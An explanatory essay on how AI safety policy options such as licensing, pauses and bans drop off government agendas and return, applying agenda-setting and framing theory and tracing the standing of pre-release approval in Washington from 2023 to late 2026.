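# How AI safety policy options are narrowed to a few accepted choices, and how excluded ones return

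## What it means for a policy option to be off the table

Governments could respond to the risks of advanced AI in many ways, but at any given time they seriously consider only a few. A policy option is a specific action a government could take on such a risk, described precisely enough to draft as a rule. It is off the table when the institution with authority over the question does not consider it, either because someone ruled it out or because nobody raised it. Most of the argument concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time.

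In Washington in March 2023, testing AI systems before deployment was an accepted policy option, and indefinitely halting the development of more powerful AI was not. The White House had included pre-deployment testing among the principles in its non-binding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published the previous October. On 30 March, a reporter raised an indefinite halt at the White House press briefing. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had just written in *Time* that everyone on Earth would die without one. The question drew laughter, though some of that was probably for the reporter's delivery, and Yudkowsky's claim was stark. The laughter is not evidence about whether a government could enforce a halt, or whether a halt would do more good than harm.

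Plenty of options lie between pre-release testing and an indefinite halt, and most proposals belong to one of eight families:

- Disclosure rules oblige a developer to publish or report something, such as its safety plans, its test results or serious incidents.
- Audits bring in someone other than the developer to check its claims, with access to its models or its records.
- Liability lets people whom an AI system has harmed sue for damages, or makes it easier for them to win. The state approves nothing in advance, and developers take care because they may have to pay.
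- Licensing means that a developer needs official permission before training or releasing a model.
- Limits on computing power work through the chips and data centres that training requires. A government can cap the computation in a single training run, or control who may buy the chips.
- A pause, or moratorium, halts the development of more capable AI for a time, with a stated condition for resuming.
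- A ban is a lasting legal prohibition on a defined kind of AI, such as superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields.
- International agreements commit two or more states to any of the above, with or without a new body to check that they comply.

The families overlap, since a licensing law can set its threshold in computing power and a treaty can contain a ban. *Advanced AI governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, lists temporary and permanent pauses, licensing regimes, controls on AI inputs and several sorts of international agreement together, without indicating that a politician would find some of them unmentionable. A researcher's list can therefore include options that a minister's list leaves out at the same date. Even the researcher's list is incomplete, as the review roughly estimates that it captures at best about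 70 per cent of the work on many of its questions.

Disputes over these options often involve the same few kinds of organization. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the systems and know the most about them. Government AI institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, test models and advise the rest of government. Think tanks write reports and sometimes draft bills. Campaign groups, such as PauseAI, publicly push for measures that officials have excluded.

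### A problem on the agenda, a remedy out of sight

The political scientist John Kingdon based his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* on the distinction between agendas and alternatives, which people in AI policy often blur. Kingdon uses "agenda" to mean the list of subjects to which officials and those close to them pay serious attention at a given time. The alternatives are the courses of action they consider for a subject on that list. Presidents, members of Congress and other prominent figures have the most effect on which subjects come up, while the alternatives come mostly from specialists who work out of public view, such as civil servants, congressional staff and academics.

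So whether a government takes AI risk seriously is one question, and whether it is considering a licence requirement is another. A yes to the first is weak evidence for a yes to the second. School policy shows how far apart they can drift. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, recalls a time when the only thing policymakers discussed about public education was how much more money to give the schools each year. Education was on the agenda every year. Letting parents choose a school was not among the alternatives until advocates, the Center among them, argued for it. (The Center is telling its own success story, so its share of the credit deserves some doubt.)

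An AI policy option may be missing simply because nobody has drafted it, and this explanation should be checked first. *Advanced AI governance* found more organised work on characterising the problem than on drafting concrete proposals. An official who is convinced of the danger and asks what to do about it may find many arguments but very little that a lawyer could turn into a bill.

Kingdon's distinction helps show where an option dropped out, but is less useful for identifying who wanted it gone. He writes a lot about how ideas fare among specialists and about policy windows, the short periods when a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. He writes less about people with an interest in keeping a proposal from being considered.

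### Issues that never come up

E. E. Schattschneider argued in *The Semi-Sovereign People* (1960) that a society contains far more possible disputes than its politics has room for, so the disputes compete for space. He called this competition the conflict of conflicts. Parties, committees and voting rules make some disputes easy to conduct and others nearly impossible, which he called the mobilization of bias. Suppose a legislature splits over whether national or state authorities should regulate AI. Members take sides and committees hold hearings on that question, but no committee schedules a hearing on whether developers should need a licence, even though nobody has argued against licensing.

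The handbook chapter *E. E. Schattschneider* also highlights his interest in the struggle between the "privatization" and the "socialization" of issues. A dispute is private while only the original parties take part, and becomes social when one of them, usually the one that is losing, brings in a wider public. A disagreement between a developer and a government institute over test access is private in this sense until somebody takes it to a newspaper.

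Bachrach and Baratz turned Schattschneider's observation into an account of power in the 1962 article "Two Faces of Power" and developed it further a year later. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) describes nondecision-making as the practice of confining decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. It distinguishes this from deciding not to act. A minister who reads a proposal for an AI pause and rejects it has made a decision. If her officials never send her the proposal because they know how she would react, she makes no decision and, unlike a rejection, the omission leaves no record in the file.

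Their clearest example comes from a study of a small town given the pseudonym Springdale. The school administrators there had basic grievances, but they knew that rural values dominated the town, that it traditionally settled every issue by unanimous vote, and that few of its leaders were professionals like themselves. They kept quiet, so there was no request for anyone to refuse.

Bachrach and Baratz concede that a nondecision, an event that did not happen, is invisible, but they hold that an investigator can find what produced it, both the unvoiced grievance and the rules and values that made voicing it look hopeless. In an AI ministry, these might be a memo on a moratorium that its writer never sent and an instruction to bring forward only measures that industry would welcome.

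In *Nondecisions and Power*, Debnam (1975) argued that the concept of a nondecision had never become a useful analytic tool and that the ordinary study of decisions could serve the same purpose. He also objected that the concept conflates covert control with a general bias in the system. This last objection is important because covert control implies that someone exercised it, and anyone who alleges it should be able to say who. A general bias can keep an option off the agenda without anyone suppressing it, as when the Springdale administrators silenced themselves. Anyone who calls the absence of a licensing bill a nondecision should therefore specify which of the two they mean, and without evidence of covert control they can claim only a general bias.

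Bachrach and Baratz sort the reasons people comply, and suggest using the same categories to study nondecisions. People may fear a sanction (power), accept that a demand is reasonable (authority), follow those they respect (influence), or conform without noticing that they had a choice (manipulation). Four officials might each leave a pause out of their advice for a different one of these reasons. The first fears for her career, the second has worked through the problem and concluded that no one could enforce a pause, the third has noticed that the experts he admires never mention it, and the fourth has never heard of the idea. Their memos would look identical, although only the second official has rejected the pause on its merits.

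### The Overton window

The best-known idea in this area, the Overton window, began as an answer to donors. Joseph Overton was a senior vice president at the Mackinac Center, and prospective donors were asking why they should fund a think tank when politicians pass the laws. According to the Mackinac Center, he replied that politicians can pass only what falls within a narrow range, bounded by what is popular "or at least their sense of it", and that a think tank can change what is popular. He called the range "the window of political possibilities". His colleagues renamed it for him after he died in a plane crash in 2003.

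The Overton window is the range of policies that politicians "believe they can support and still win re-election", according to the Mackinac Center's website, as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *How Trump and Sanders broke the Overton window*. The Center uses schooling as an example. Possible policies range from no government involvement at all to compulsory attendance at federally controlled schools, and virtually no politician endorses either extreme. Politicians do champion policies in between, such as tax-funded districts, charter schools and regulated private schools. The window also moves over time. Federal law once prohibited the sale of alcohol, but virtually no politician would bring that back today. According to the Center, a politician can shift the window by endorsing something outside it, but this is rare, and the window usually moves because a society's values slowly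 change.

People now often use the term "Overton window" more loosely than its original meaning. The Mackinac Center has collected mentions of it in connection with baseball players and subscription fees for heated car seats, and from technology commentators who worry that it keeps them from raising concerns about AI. Those commentators face a real constraint on what they can say without embarrassment, but the original concept concerns what politicians can support and still win re-election.

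The window describes the behaviour of elected politicians quite well but explains little of it, because it describes a range without identifying who set it. The Mackinac Center's answer is "society", yet in its own story about schools, an organised group with a programme and donors changed what society would accept. The definition also depends on what politicians "believe", and they can misread the public, so a measure with majority support may still lie outside the window if they think they would lose their seats for backing it. Nor are policies inside the window necessarily good. The Center grants that falsehoods and honest mistakes can move the window, and gives the underestimate of Medicare's costs in the 1960s as a probable example.

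Overton arranged the policy options in a field along one line, from less government to more, but AI policy options are harder to order this way. It is unclear, for example, whether a six-month pause on the largest training runs is more extreme than permanent strict liability for every AI product. The pause interferes more with a few companies for a short time, while the liability rule affects thousands of companies permanently. Someone who asks only whether an option is "outside the window" can easily miss that people object to different features of it.

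### What reporters treat as debatable

Journalists also have a range of views they treat as acceptable, and it does not depend on votes. *The Uncensored War* (1986), Daniel Hallin's book on press coverage of Vietnam, describes this range. Rosen (2009) explains Hallin's model as a doughnut. The hole is the sphere of consensus, the ring is the sphere of legitimate debate (Hallin's term was legitimate controversy), and everything outside the ring is the sphere of deviance. Reporters assume that everyone agrees with views in the sphere of consensus, so they see no need to present another side. They take care to cover legitimate debate in a balanced way. They ignore or mock views in the sphere of deviance, and do not feel that this breaks any professional rule.

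American policy once set a written limit on which political views broadcasters had to air. The Fairness Doctrine required them to balance opposing views, but the regulator specified that they did not have to give any time to Communists.

Hallin's model fits the laughter of March 2023 well enough, though one exchange at one briefing is weak evidence about a whole press corps. The model also covers omission, which is less visible than ridicule. If reporters take it for granted that AI development will continue, they have no reason to rebut a halt, so they leave it out of the story. The model's weakness is that it dates from a time when a few large outlets shared a common audience, whereas today one audience may regard a ban on superintelligence as common sense while another regards it as a joke. Coverage also does not decide what governments do, since a parliamentary committee can take evidence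 for months on a measure that no newspaper mentions.

### Why some narrowing is unavoidable

Policymakers can have good reason to keep a list of options short. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) starts from the premise that they face many complex problems with limited attention and resources, so only some of the problems can reach the agenda. The same limits apply to remedies. A ministry that took all eight families of AI options seriously, with three or four variants of each, would have about thirty proposals to draft, cost and consult on, and it would probably enact none of them for years.

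Some options are also bad and should be dropped early. Kingdon found that specialists discard ideas they think are unworkable, which is a large part of their job. The United States, for example, tried Prohibition and repealed it, so a politician who declines to reopen the subject can cite that record.

Bachrach and Baratz borrow a phrase from the political theorist Carl Friedrich that helps separate this kind of exclusion from worse kinds. For Friedrich, authority depends on "the potentiality of reasoned elaboration", meaning that people defer to a judgement because they believe good reasons for it exist, whether or not anyone has spelled them out. Much of the everyday narrowing of policy options works this way. When a senior official calls an AI treaty unrealistic, for example, her colleagues assume she has thought about verification and what rival states would do. Perhaps she has, and the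 lack of written reasons shows only that nobody has checked. Her authority was false if someone asks for her reasons and she has none to give.

### Framings, elite consensus and official procedures

A person needs to know what caused an exclusion before they can check it. In an imaginary country, for example, licensing could drop out of consideration in at least three ways.

Officials might describe AI risk as criminals misusing chatbots, which makes policing and heavier sentences seem the natural remedies and licences for developers seem irrelevant. This is a framing, a way of describing a problem that draws attention to some causes and remedies and away from others. Or the officials might accept that developers are part of the problem, but hear from everyone they consult that licences would shield the largest companies from competition. That is an elite consensus, an agreement among the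 officials, experts, executives and funders whom decision-makers listen to, and it may be correct. Or licensing might get onto an official long list and then be rejected during option appraisal, the procedure that cuts a long list to a short one by set criteria, because one criterion favours measures that an existing agency can run on its present budget.

Framing, consensus and procedure each leave evidence in a different place. A framing shows in the wording of speeches and terms of reference, often chosen by people who did not mean to exclude anything. A consensus shows in the list of those who gave evidence or sat on the advisory panel. A procedure usually produces a document with criteria and scores, which makes it the easiest of the three to challenge. In practice they overlap, since the experts who share a consensus may also write the appraisal criteria. The distinction still matters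 to anyone who wants to bring an option back, because a favourable opinion poll does not help a licensing scheme that failed on a budget criterion, and a better cost estimate does not help one that the whole advisory panel thinks eccentric.

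## Listing the options and recording where each one stands

An official who works only from her own ministry's list of options cannot see what it leaves out. She needs a longer list from outside sources, with a note on each option's standing, meaning how seriously a named institution treats that option at a given date.

### Building a list longer than the official one

A published survey of proposals is the quickest starting point. *Advanced AI governance* separates proposals that use existing laws and institutions from those that need new ones. The distinction is worth copying because a government can often use an existing power without asking the legislature. But the review mostly leaves out unpublished work, and some serious proposals circulate privately. By early November 2026, Anthropic had shown members of Congress its own draft bill. The law firm Baker Botts summarizes the bill's terms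 in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

Opponents of an option are useful too, since an objection often contains an alternative. The James Madison Institute, a think tank, argues that if the White House vets models before release, it can extract concessions from developers who need its approval to earn anything. Someone who accepts this objection but still wants a way to stop a dangerous model could give the decision to a court, as Anthropic's draft does. Only the Department of Commerce could act, and only by asking a federal judge to halt the model. It would have to show that the model posed a foreseeable danger in the near future, either of damage above $1 billion or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Only three causes would count: biological weapons, cyberattacks and a model's escape from its developer's control. (A developer wrote these limits for its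 own industry, so they deserve a sceptical reading, but they still belong on the list.)

Foreign governments may already use policies that a domestic debate treats as hypothetical. The James Madison Institute cites as a warning the Chinese government's power to veto the AI products its citizens use.

Older debates about other industries supply further options. Representative Pramila Jayapal modeled her National AI Charter Act on the oversight of national banks. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), a company would need a charter to operate and would have to seek reapproval every ten years. Drug regulators approve a product instead of a company, and American atomic-energy law controls sensitive research by classifying it. An AI law could copy any of these, and listing them all as "licensing" would hide the differences.

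### Splitting bundled demands

Campaigners and expert witnesses often ask for several things at once. For example, "Halt training until a new agency is ready, and never build superintelligence" combines a pause, a new agency and a permanent ban. A legislature could enact any one of these without the others, which is a good test of whether to split a demand into separate entries. A minister who thinks a ban is unenforceable may reject the whole demand. If the list has only one entry for it, the pause and the agency will be recorded as rejected even though she never considered them.

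Besides charters, Jayapal's framework includes federal approval of high-risk systems before release, a rule against owning both AI infrastructure and AI systems, and board seats for union and public-interest representatives. A member of Congress who opposes the framework because of the union seats has not taken a position on approval before release.

Licensing also needs to be split into separate options. A government can license a company once and then let it release what it likes, or it can approve each model separately. Either way, the law must settle who decides and what happens if they miss the deadline. Options can always be split further, so it makes sense to stop when the same people would support or oppose both halves for the same reasons.

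### A six-step scale of standing

The scale below is provisional, and nobody has tested whether two people using it on the same documents would agree.

1. Unmentioned: no document from the institution refers to the option.
2. Dismissed: someone who speaks for the institution has set the option aside, with or without giving reasons.
3. Discussed: officials or members have considered it on the record, or credible reports describe them doing so, but nobody has put a drafted text into the institution's procedure.
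4. Formally proposed: someone entitled to do so has put a drafted text into that procedure, for example by introducing a bill.
5. Officially endorsed: the institution has adopted the option as its own position, for example by a vote of the full chamber or in a government policy paper.
6. In force: a binding rule applies now.

Each entry needs an institution, a date and a document. "Two members introduced a pre-release review bill in the House of Representatives on 10 November 2026" includes all three, and anyone can look up the bill. Nobody can check "Licensing is back on the table" because it includes none of them.

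The steps rank the options but don't measure the distance between them. Moving an option from discussed to formally proposed may take a week of drafting, while moving it from formally proposed to officially endorsed may take ten years. It is also debatable whether a dismissed option should rank above an unmentioned one. The argument for ranking it higher is that a dismissal leaves a record that someone can contest, whereas Bachrach and Baratz's nondecisions leave no such record. But officials who have publicly laughed at an idea may find it harder to take up than one they have never heard of.

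Options can move down the scale. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). AGORA, a public database of AI laws and proposals, marks the order as "now defunct" in its entry for the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

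The most common borderline case is an outline that legislators publish without introducing a bill. On the scale above, it counts as "discussed", but AGORA labels one such Senate outline, the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), "proposed". Either convention works, but switching between them makes an option's status appear to change when it hasn't.

### Worked example: licensing in the United States, 2023 to December 2026

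The option is to require developers to get a license or other government approval before releasing a model. Its standing in Washington rose, fell and partly recovered in under four years.

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that the government "might consider a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above a threshold of capabilities. The Washington Times (2023) reported that he said the country "needs" such requirements, which is stronger than the words it quoted. But he did go further that day, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *ChatGPT chief calls for AI rules*, by proposing an agency to license large models, along with safety regulations and tests that models must pass before release.

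In the official record, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, other witnesses make different proposals. The psychologist Gary Marcus asks for a Cabinet-level organization and suggests an international agency, while IBM's Christina Montgomery argues for "precision regulation" at the point where the technology meets society. The witnesses did not unanimously request licences, so the hearing supports an entry of "discussed" for several options. The following month, the executive director of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, told a House committee that the country might need a new body "to license AI software".

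In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published the outline that AGORA lists. Companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would register with an independent oversight body. To hold a licence, they would need programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. AGORA dates the outline to 7 September, while Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* dates the announcement to 8 September. Blumenthal hoped for a detailed legislative proposal by the end of the year. The copy that AGORA collected in September 2024 is still an outline under five headings.

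The retreat that followed is harder to document, because much of it concerns regulation in general. Biden's order had not created a licence, so its repeal is weak evidence about licensing. In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which targeted state AI laws. The administration's March 2026 policy framework is more relevant because, according to the National Law Review, it favoured existing agencies over a new AI regulator. That counts against the Blumenthal-Hawley version, which needed a new body, but leaves open a licence from an existing agency.

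Then, in April 2026, Anthropic previewed Mythos, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. By early May, the administration was reportedly considering requiring government clearance before certain frontier models could be released, according to the National Law Review. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, publicly compared the idea to a Food and Drug Administration review. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early, unsigned draft of an executive order would have made the vetting mandatory.

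A later draft was voluntary and included a request for 90 days' access. Hours before the ceremony, Trump postponed the signing (The Washington Times, 2026), after industry complaints of overregulation (Defense One, 2026). On 2 June he signed a narrower version, Executive Order 14409.

Several news outlets and law firms reported that this order rules out mandatory licensing. The official text, which the Federal Register published on 5 June as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is more limited. Under section 3, agencies must design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. Section 3(c) opens with the words "Nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize", and what follows is a mandatory "licensing, preclearance,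 or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new AI models. (Preclearance means approval in advance.)

Section 3 gives nobody the power to create a licence, but it does not forbid one. Congress can still pass a licensing law, and an agency with a relevant power under another statute keeps it, because section 5 preserves departments' legal authority. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created mandatory licensing by executive order without a statute behind it, and the order invokes none. If that is right, Trump gave up very little in section 3(c). Section 3(c) is still good evidence of what the White House was willing to endorse that day, and "dismissed" is a fair entry.

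Readers of the summaries could easily have missed this. Defense One wrote that the order "forbids" agencies to impose licensing, and a law firm's article in the National Law Review, *Balancing Innovation and Risk*, called the clause "an explicit prohibition". The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), dropped the words "in this section", so the disclaimer appears to cover the whole order. The Congressional Research Service more carefully described the order as "stopping short of formal licensing".

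The government's next actions make the entry harder to write. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos, out of public access. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, acknowledging that the government had requested this. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* sets out this sequence and argues that the voluntary framework is voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already called it a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Axios' *AI+ Government* used the term "shadow AI policy", meaning case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

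OpenAI's statement is strong evidence that officials could influence the timing of a release. It is weaker evidence of licensing, because a licence is a rule with terms that a developer can read and try to meet. Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October. Adam Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two count as one source. The best solution is to split the option again and give case-by-case clearance by the executive its own entry, with a note that the evidence is conduct, not a published rule.

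In mid-September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft bill that would let the federal government block unsafe AI models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which cites Reuters. Representative Jayapal released her charter framework on 1 October.

On 10 November Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to certain models before release, and the agency would have 30 days to evaluate them, with a possible 30 more. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying a model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The bill would therefore make approval compulsory,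 with an exception for government delay, but would not require the company to hold a licence.

| Date | Institution | What happened | Evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | Senate | Altman proposes licences and an agency to issue them | The Washington Times; Arkansas Democrat-Gazette | Discussed |
| June 2023 | House | CSET's director raises licensing in testimony | CSET | Discussed |
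| 7 September 2023 | Senate | Blumenthal and Hawley publish a licensing outline | Text in AGORA | Discussed |
| March 2026 | White House | Policy framework favours existing agencies | National Law Review | Dismissed, for a new regulator only |
| Early May 2026 | White House | Officials reportedly consider mandatory clearance | National Law Review | Discussed |
| 2 June 2026 | White House | Trump signs Executive Order 14409, with voluntary access only | Text in Federal Register | Dismissed |
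| 26 June to 8 July 2026 | White House | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 at the government's request, then launches it broadly | Center for American Progress | Separate entry: clearance in practice, no published rule |
| 14 September 2026 | Senate | Report of a draft with power to block unsafe models | Stan | Discussed |
| 1 October 2026 | House | Jayapal releases her charter framework | Broadband Breakfast | Discussed |
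| 10 November 2026 | House | Gottheimer and Lawler introduce their bill | MeriTalk | Formally proposed |

At the start of December 2026, compulsory approval before release had been formally proposed in the House, was under discussion in the Senate, and had been dismissed in writing by the White House. Democrats had just won both chambers, but in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, Crowell & Moring (2026) judged that divided government left the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain. The *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described several competing plans in Congress, including a reworked FRONTIER Act with more disclosure and auditing.

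The table could still be missing earlier bills, so it is worth searching Congress's own records for them. The Congressional Research Service mentions one from 2025, H.R. 6356, that would require evaluation before deployment. Because evaluation differs from approval, it needs its own entry.

### Common errors in the record

Any member of Congress can introduce a bill, so an introduction shows little more than that at least one member wants the option. MeriTalk names two sponsors for the American AI Security Act and reports no progress beyond its referral to committees. Introduction is equally weak evidence of support for the bills to ban superintelligence. Dating a bill's introduction from a press release can cause a smaller error. Gottheimer announced his bill on 18 September but introduced it on 10 November, so a record based on the announcement would have been seven weeks early.

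Pre-release approval may be untried in American law, but the James Madison Institute says the Chinese government already requires it. The Institute opposes vetting and uses China as a cautionary tale, so the entry should wait until someone has read the Chinese rules. Even if the rules confirm the Institute's description, the Chinese system also controls what AI products may say, and its existence would show only that a state can run an approval regime, not that the regime makes dangerous models safer.

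People can lose track of a policy option's history within three years. In 2023 the head of the best-known AI company asked the Senate for licensing, and two senators from opposing parties proposed it in writing. Someone who began following AI policy in 2025, when Washington favored deregulation, could easily assume that licensing had always been a fringe idea. The belief that Trump banned licensing in June 2026 could mislead people in the same way, because the summaries are easier to find and remember than section 3(c).

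Press attention is a poor guide to where an option stands. In May 2026, coverage of leaked plans and one official's analogy could have led readers to think mandatory clearance was about to become policy, but within a month Trump had signed a voluntary scheme. News about the midterm elections could be misread in a similar way. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. In Kingdon's terms, that puts the subject on the agenda, but it does not show which remedy those voters wanted. The unpublished framework may have affected developers more than any of the bills, even though reporters could not quote from it.

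## Finding the framings that rule options out

A record of standing shows when an option rose or fell, but not why. One possible reason is the framing of the problem.

The political scientist Robert Entman gave the best-known account of framing in a 1993 article, "Framing: Toward Clarification of a Fractured Paradigm". He wrote that to frame something is to select some aspects of it and make them more noticeable in a text. A complete frame defines a problem, names a cause, makes a moral judgement and recommends a remedy. Entman's example was the Cold War frame in American news, in which civil wars abroad were the problem, communist rebels the cause, atheistic aggression the moral charge, and American support for the other side the remedy. A reader who accepted the first three parts had little reason to consider other remedies, such as land reform.

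Entman located frames in four places: the speaker's mind, the text, the audience's minds and the surrounding culture. A minister can therefore use a frame that her listeners do not share, so quoting her speech proves only that she used it.

### A test for what a frame leaves out

Entman's four functions can be turned into a test:

1. State the frame in four parts (problem, cause, moral judgement, remedy), in words that its holders would accept.
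2. Go through the long list of options and mark each one that a holder could propose without contradicting herself or changing the subject.
3. List the options that remain. They are unsayable in the sense that anyone who raises them must first dispute or widen the description of the problem.

Some of the remaining options contradict the frame, so their advocates have to argue against it. For example, someone who believes that nobody can slow AI down cannot coherently propose a pause. Other options address a problem that the frame omits, so their advocates may only have to mention them. A senator worried about China may have nothing against board seats for workers but has no reason to bring them up.

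The test predicts which options a frame will exclude, but it cannot show that they were excluded. Showing that requires dated evidence that an option was taken less seriously after the frame became widely accepted, and that the people who dropped the option gave reasons based on the frame. Without such evidence, the test is too easy to pass, because every description leaves something out, including the one the tester prefers.

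The table applies the test to four framings common in AI policy. The last one is a choice between two descriptions, so it has two rows.

| Framing | Problem | Cause | Moral judgement | Remedies that fit | Options that drop out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race with China | A rival could gain a decisive lead | Foreign investment, and rules that slow domestic developers | Falling behind is reckless | Chip export controls, public investment, protection against theft | A pause by one country, caps on domestic training runs |
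| Safety as a cost to innovation | People lose the benefits of delayed products | Rules against speculative harms | Builders deserve freedom until they do damage | Existing law, voluntary standards | Licensing, pauses, bans |
| Progress as inevitable | Society is unprepared | The technology's own momentum | Adapting is realistic, resisting is naive | Training, guidance, inventories of AI systems | Pauses, bans, declining to adopt a system |
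| Extinction risk first | Humans could lose control of AI | Developers building what they cannot control | Nobody may gamble with everyone's lives | Testing, pauses, bans, treaties | Labour rights, discrimination law, antitrust |
| Present harms first | AI already hurts people | Companies with too much power | Speculation diverts help from victims | Labour rights, discrimination law, antitrust | Superintelligence bans, treaties on future systems |

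### AI as a race with China

People who describe AI as a race have a serious argument. They expect AI to bring military and economic power, which an authoritarian government would use for surveillance and coercion. They argue that if the United States slows down and China does not, dangerous systems will still be built, but by a country more likely to misuse them. Vice President JD Vance combined these concerns at a summit in Paris in February 2025, warning that excessive regulation could kill the industry and that authoritarian regimes were already using AI against other countries. A month later, OpenAI told the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030.

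Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, collects these statements to attack them. People conclude from the race that a country must give up safety oversight to win, a belief he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". He finds that it assumes a lead in AI lasts, regulation slows developers down a lot, and extra speed adds more to national security than oversight would. Against the first assumption, he cites a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. If leads vanish that fast, they are hardly worth a permanent sacrifice. But this figure will not settle the argument, because someone who believes in the race can read it as proof that America has no time to spare.

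A pause by the United States alone contradicts the race frame, but a treaty by itself does not. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on nuclear weapons while competing to build them. An official who cites the race to reject a treaty needs a further claim, such as that China would cheat, and evidence for it.

Licensing is a less obvious case, because whether the race framing rules it out depends on the licence's purpose. A licence to protect consumers looks like a handicap in a race, but state control over a release is acceptable if the reason is national security. The Trump administration disclaimed mandatory licensing in June 2026, but ten days later it used export controls, a national-security tool, against two Anthropic models. An advocate who hears that licensing is impossible in a race should ask what the speaker assumes the licence would be for.

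A framing can also keep an option under consideration but change its purpose. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the power of AI companies, gives the example of the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme of public investment. Its backers presented it as a counterweight to the concentration of resources in the industry. President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 recast it as a project for national competitiveness. A record that listed the programme only as "public computing for researchers" would not show this change.

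Speeches and submissions show how common the race frame is, but they are poorer evidence of its effect on decisions than votes are. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, whose supporters had warned that America would otherwise lose the race to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Both chambers had heard the warning, so the frame cannot have been decisive on its own.

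### Safety as a cost to innovation

The case for treating safety rules as a burden rests on historical examples. Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer, defends "permissionless innovation", under which the government enforces existing law and helps industry set voluntary standards. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) reject his conclusion for AI but present the evidence for it fairly. They think overregulation of nuclear power probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because people kept breathing pollution from other fuels. They contrast the early internet, which the American government mostly left alone, with the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a law on home taping that personal computers soon made nearly obsolete.

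This framing appeared in the debate over California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have put documentation and review requirements on the largest developers for their most advanced models. Eight Democratic members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that they were "very concerned" about its effect on the state's "innovation economy", and he vetoed it. AI Now sees the episode as the start of a wider habit of setting regulation against innovation. But in his veto message, Newsom also objected that the bill covered only large, expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security. A supporter of strict regulation could have made the same objection to the bill's design.

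Once people place every option on a line from fast to safe, they stop asking how much each measure would slow anything down. Protection for whistleblowers and a ban on large training runs both get called "regulation". Campaigners for stricter rules often accept the same line and ask for a point nearer the safe end.

The public favors safety more than the frame's popularity among politicians would suggest. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. In a conjoint experiment, respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals whose features varied at random. Each proposal prioritized either innovation or safety, relied on either governments or companies, and worked either nationally or internationally. Putting safety first made people 12 percentage points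 more likely to choose a proposal than putting innovation first. The gaps on the other two features were about a quarter as large. Respondents preferred safety in every country, although the difference in China was not statistically significant. The preference was weaker among people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs, the group from which most officials come.

One result is relevant to the race frame. Respondents in five countries preferred international to national regulation, but Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people's views reflect their country's competitive position. That is plausible, but the experiment did not mention a race, and China and the United States differ from the other five countries in many other ways.

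The experiment measured which policies people preferred and did not test whether describing the same proposal differently changes support for it. It also forced a trade-off, since respondents could not choose a proposal that gave equal priority to innovation and safety. The proposals covered AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, so the 12 points provide little evidence about support for a pause in frontier development. A researcher could measure framing directly by showing two groups the same licensing bill, described to one as consumer protection and to the other as a defence against China.

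### Radical optionality, and what it leaves out

Winter and Bullock reject the trade-off. They argue that some measures would reduce risk without meaningfully slowing innovation, and that governments should adopt these now while building the ability to regulate well later. They call this strategy radical optionality. It starts from the possibility that AI will transform society within ten years in ways nobody can yet predict. They argue that a technology with such military importance will need some government oversight, and that the institutions to provide it take years to build.

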